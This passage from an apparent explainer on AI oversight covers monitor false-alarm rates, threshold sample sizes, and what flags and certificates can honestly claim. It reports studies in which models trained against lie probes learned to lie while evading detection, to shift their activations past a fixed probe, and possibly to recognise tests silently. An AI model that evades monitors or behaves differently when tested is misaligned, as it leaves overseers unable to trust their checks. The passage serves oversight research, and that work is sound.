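Agents make the problem worse because a monitor may check them at every step. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step and independent errors, a harmless ten-step task has about a 40% chance of setting off the alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Because the overseer reviews whole tasks, her budget has to be set per task.

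She also needs enough harmless examples to set the threshold. Suppose she sets it at the highest score among m harmless conversations. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5%, she needs 59 examples. For a limit of 1%, she needs 299. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so Gao's procedure did not set a threshold. None of the four settings that Gao examined met the full standard for a valid alarm, though Gao doesn't conclude that such alarms generally fail.

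### Training against the alarm

An alarm can also become less informative if developers reward the model during training for not setting it off. The model can then improve its score either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the alarm doesn't detect. The alarm is silent in both cases, so overseers can't tell them apart from the alarm alone. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

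Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this with a lie-detecting probe in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their simulated raters preferred a lie to the truth unless the probe exposed it, so an undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth scored 1 and a detected lie scored −1. If the probe catches a share p of lies, a lie scores 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average, which beats the truth only when p is below one-third. A better probe can make lies score lower than the truth on average, but any kind of lie it consistently misses still scores 2.

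Whether models learned to tell lies that evaded the probe depended on the training method. When models could try out their own answers during training, some came to lie more than 85% of the time while evading the probe. The same method produced honest models if the probe caught enough lies, or if training sufficiently penalised the model for drifting from an honest starting point. Models trained on a fixed set of answers, which allowed less exploration, lied less than 25% of the time when the probe's detection rate was realistic.

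Dashboards can cause this problem even if nobody connects the probe to the training program. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human raters a "deception alarm" amounts to the same procedure. If the people who see a display also rate the model's answers, and developers train the model on those ratings, the display becomes part of the training.

Training initially puts less pressure on internal signals than on text. Developers train a chatbot's output directly, and pressure on a chain of thought can make it less monitorable. Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for how a probe classifies its activations, but this protection disappears once developers train against the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models quickly learned to evade a fixed probe by shifting their activations to the side it classified as harmless, while keeping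 the unwanted behaviour.

When the researchers refitted the probe after each update to the model, the behaviour did change. Models complied with fewer harmful requests, often by treating them as harmless, and another model became more honest. A newly trained probe could still detect the property about as well as before. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise found that the original probe remained accurate after some training methods but not others, while retrained probes consistently recovered high accuracy.

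So the information seems to remain in the activations even when a particular probe stops finding it, which is an advantage over a text that no longer contains any sign of trouble. To retrain the probe, though, researchers need examples they know to be harmful or dishonest. Examples of toxic language are easy to find because anyone can recognise it in the output, but it is much harder to find examples of lies that nobody has caught, which are the lies an overseer most needs an internal signal to detect. The 2026 experiments also used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they may not predict how a frontier model would respond.

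Developers can create the same pressure without training on the signal. If they make ten versions of a model and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms, that version may just be the best at avoiding them. An overseer should therefore keep at least one signal that nobody uses to train models, rate answers or choose between versions. Anthropic follows part of this advice. According to Diario TI, the company says it doesn't train its models against the monitor that searches its training data for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores it.

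### What each display should claim

A flag that reads "deception detected" is worded as a diagnosis. With the single check in the example, it would be wrong about more than 99 of every 100 conversations it marked, and some users could lose their accounts as a result. A better label would give the share of recent flags that reviewers confirmed. The share has to be recent because it depends on how common harmful conversations are. If they became ten times as common, 89% of the flags from the two independent checks would be correct instead of 45%, even though the checks were the same.

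Certifying a model is harder than flagging a conversation because a certificate is a claim about future conversations. The formula for setting a threshold also gives the number of tests needed. To be 95% confident that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, all representative of real use. Even then, the result means little if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. The written descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that a model may recognise a test without saying so. A certificate therefore needs internal evidence as well as test results, and its label should state the limits of both.

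The figures in these labels are invented.

| Decision | Claim the display must support | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an answer | The reader can check the answer using what the display contains. | "Check these steps. The model may have found the answer another way." |
| Adjust a setting | Moving the control changes the replies as described, without other important changes. | "Makes replies simpler. In tests, it left safety warnings in place." |
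| Flag a conversation | A known share of flagged conversations in current traffic are harmful. | "Worth reviewing. Reviewers confirmed 45% of last month's flags." |
| Diagnose a fault | Changing the named cause, in the input or inside the model, changes the fault as predicted. | "Likely cause. Changing it removed the fault in 18 of 20 trials." Without such a test: "Unverified hypothesis." |
| Certify a model | Failures are rarer than a stated limit under stated conditions, and the model's good behaviour doesn't depend on recognising tests. | "This version had no failures in 30,000 realistic tests. Internal checks found no sign that it recognised them, but could have missed it." |
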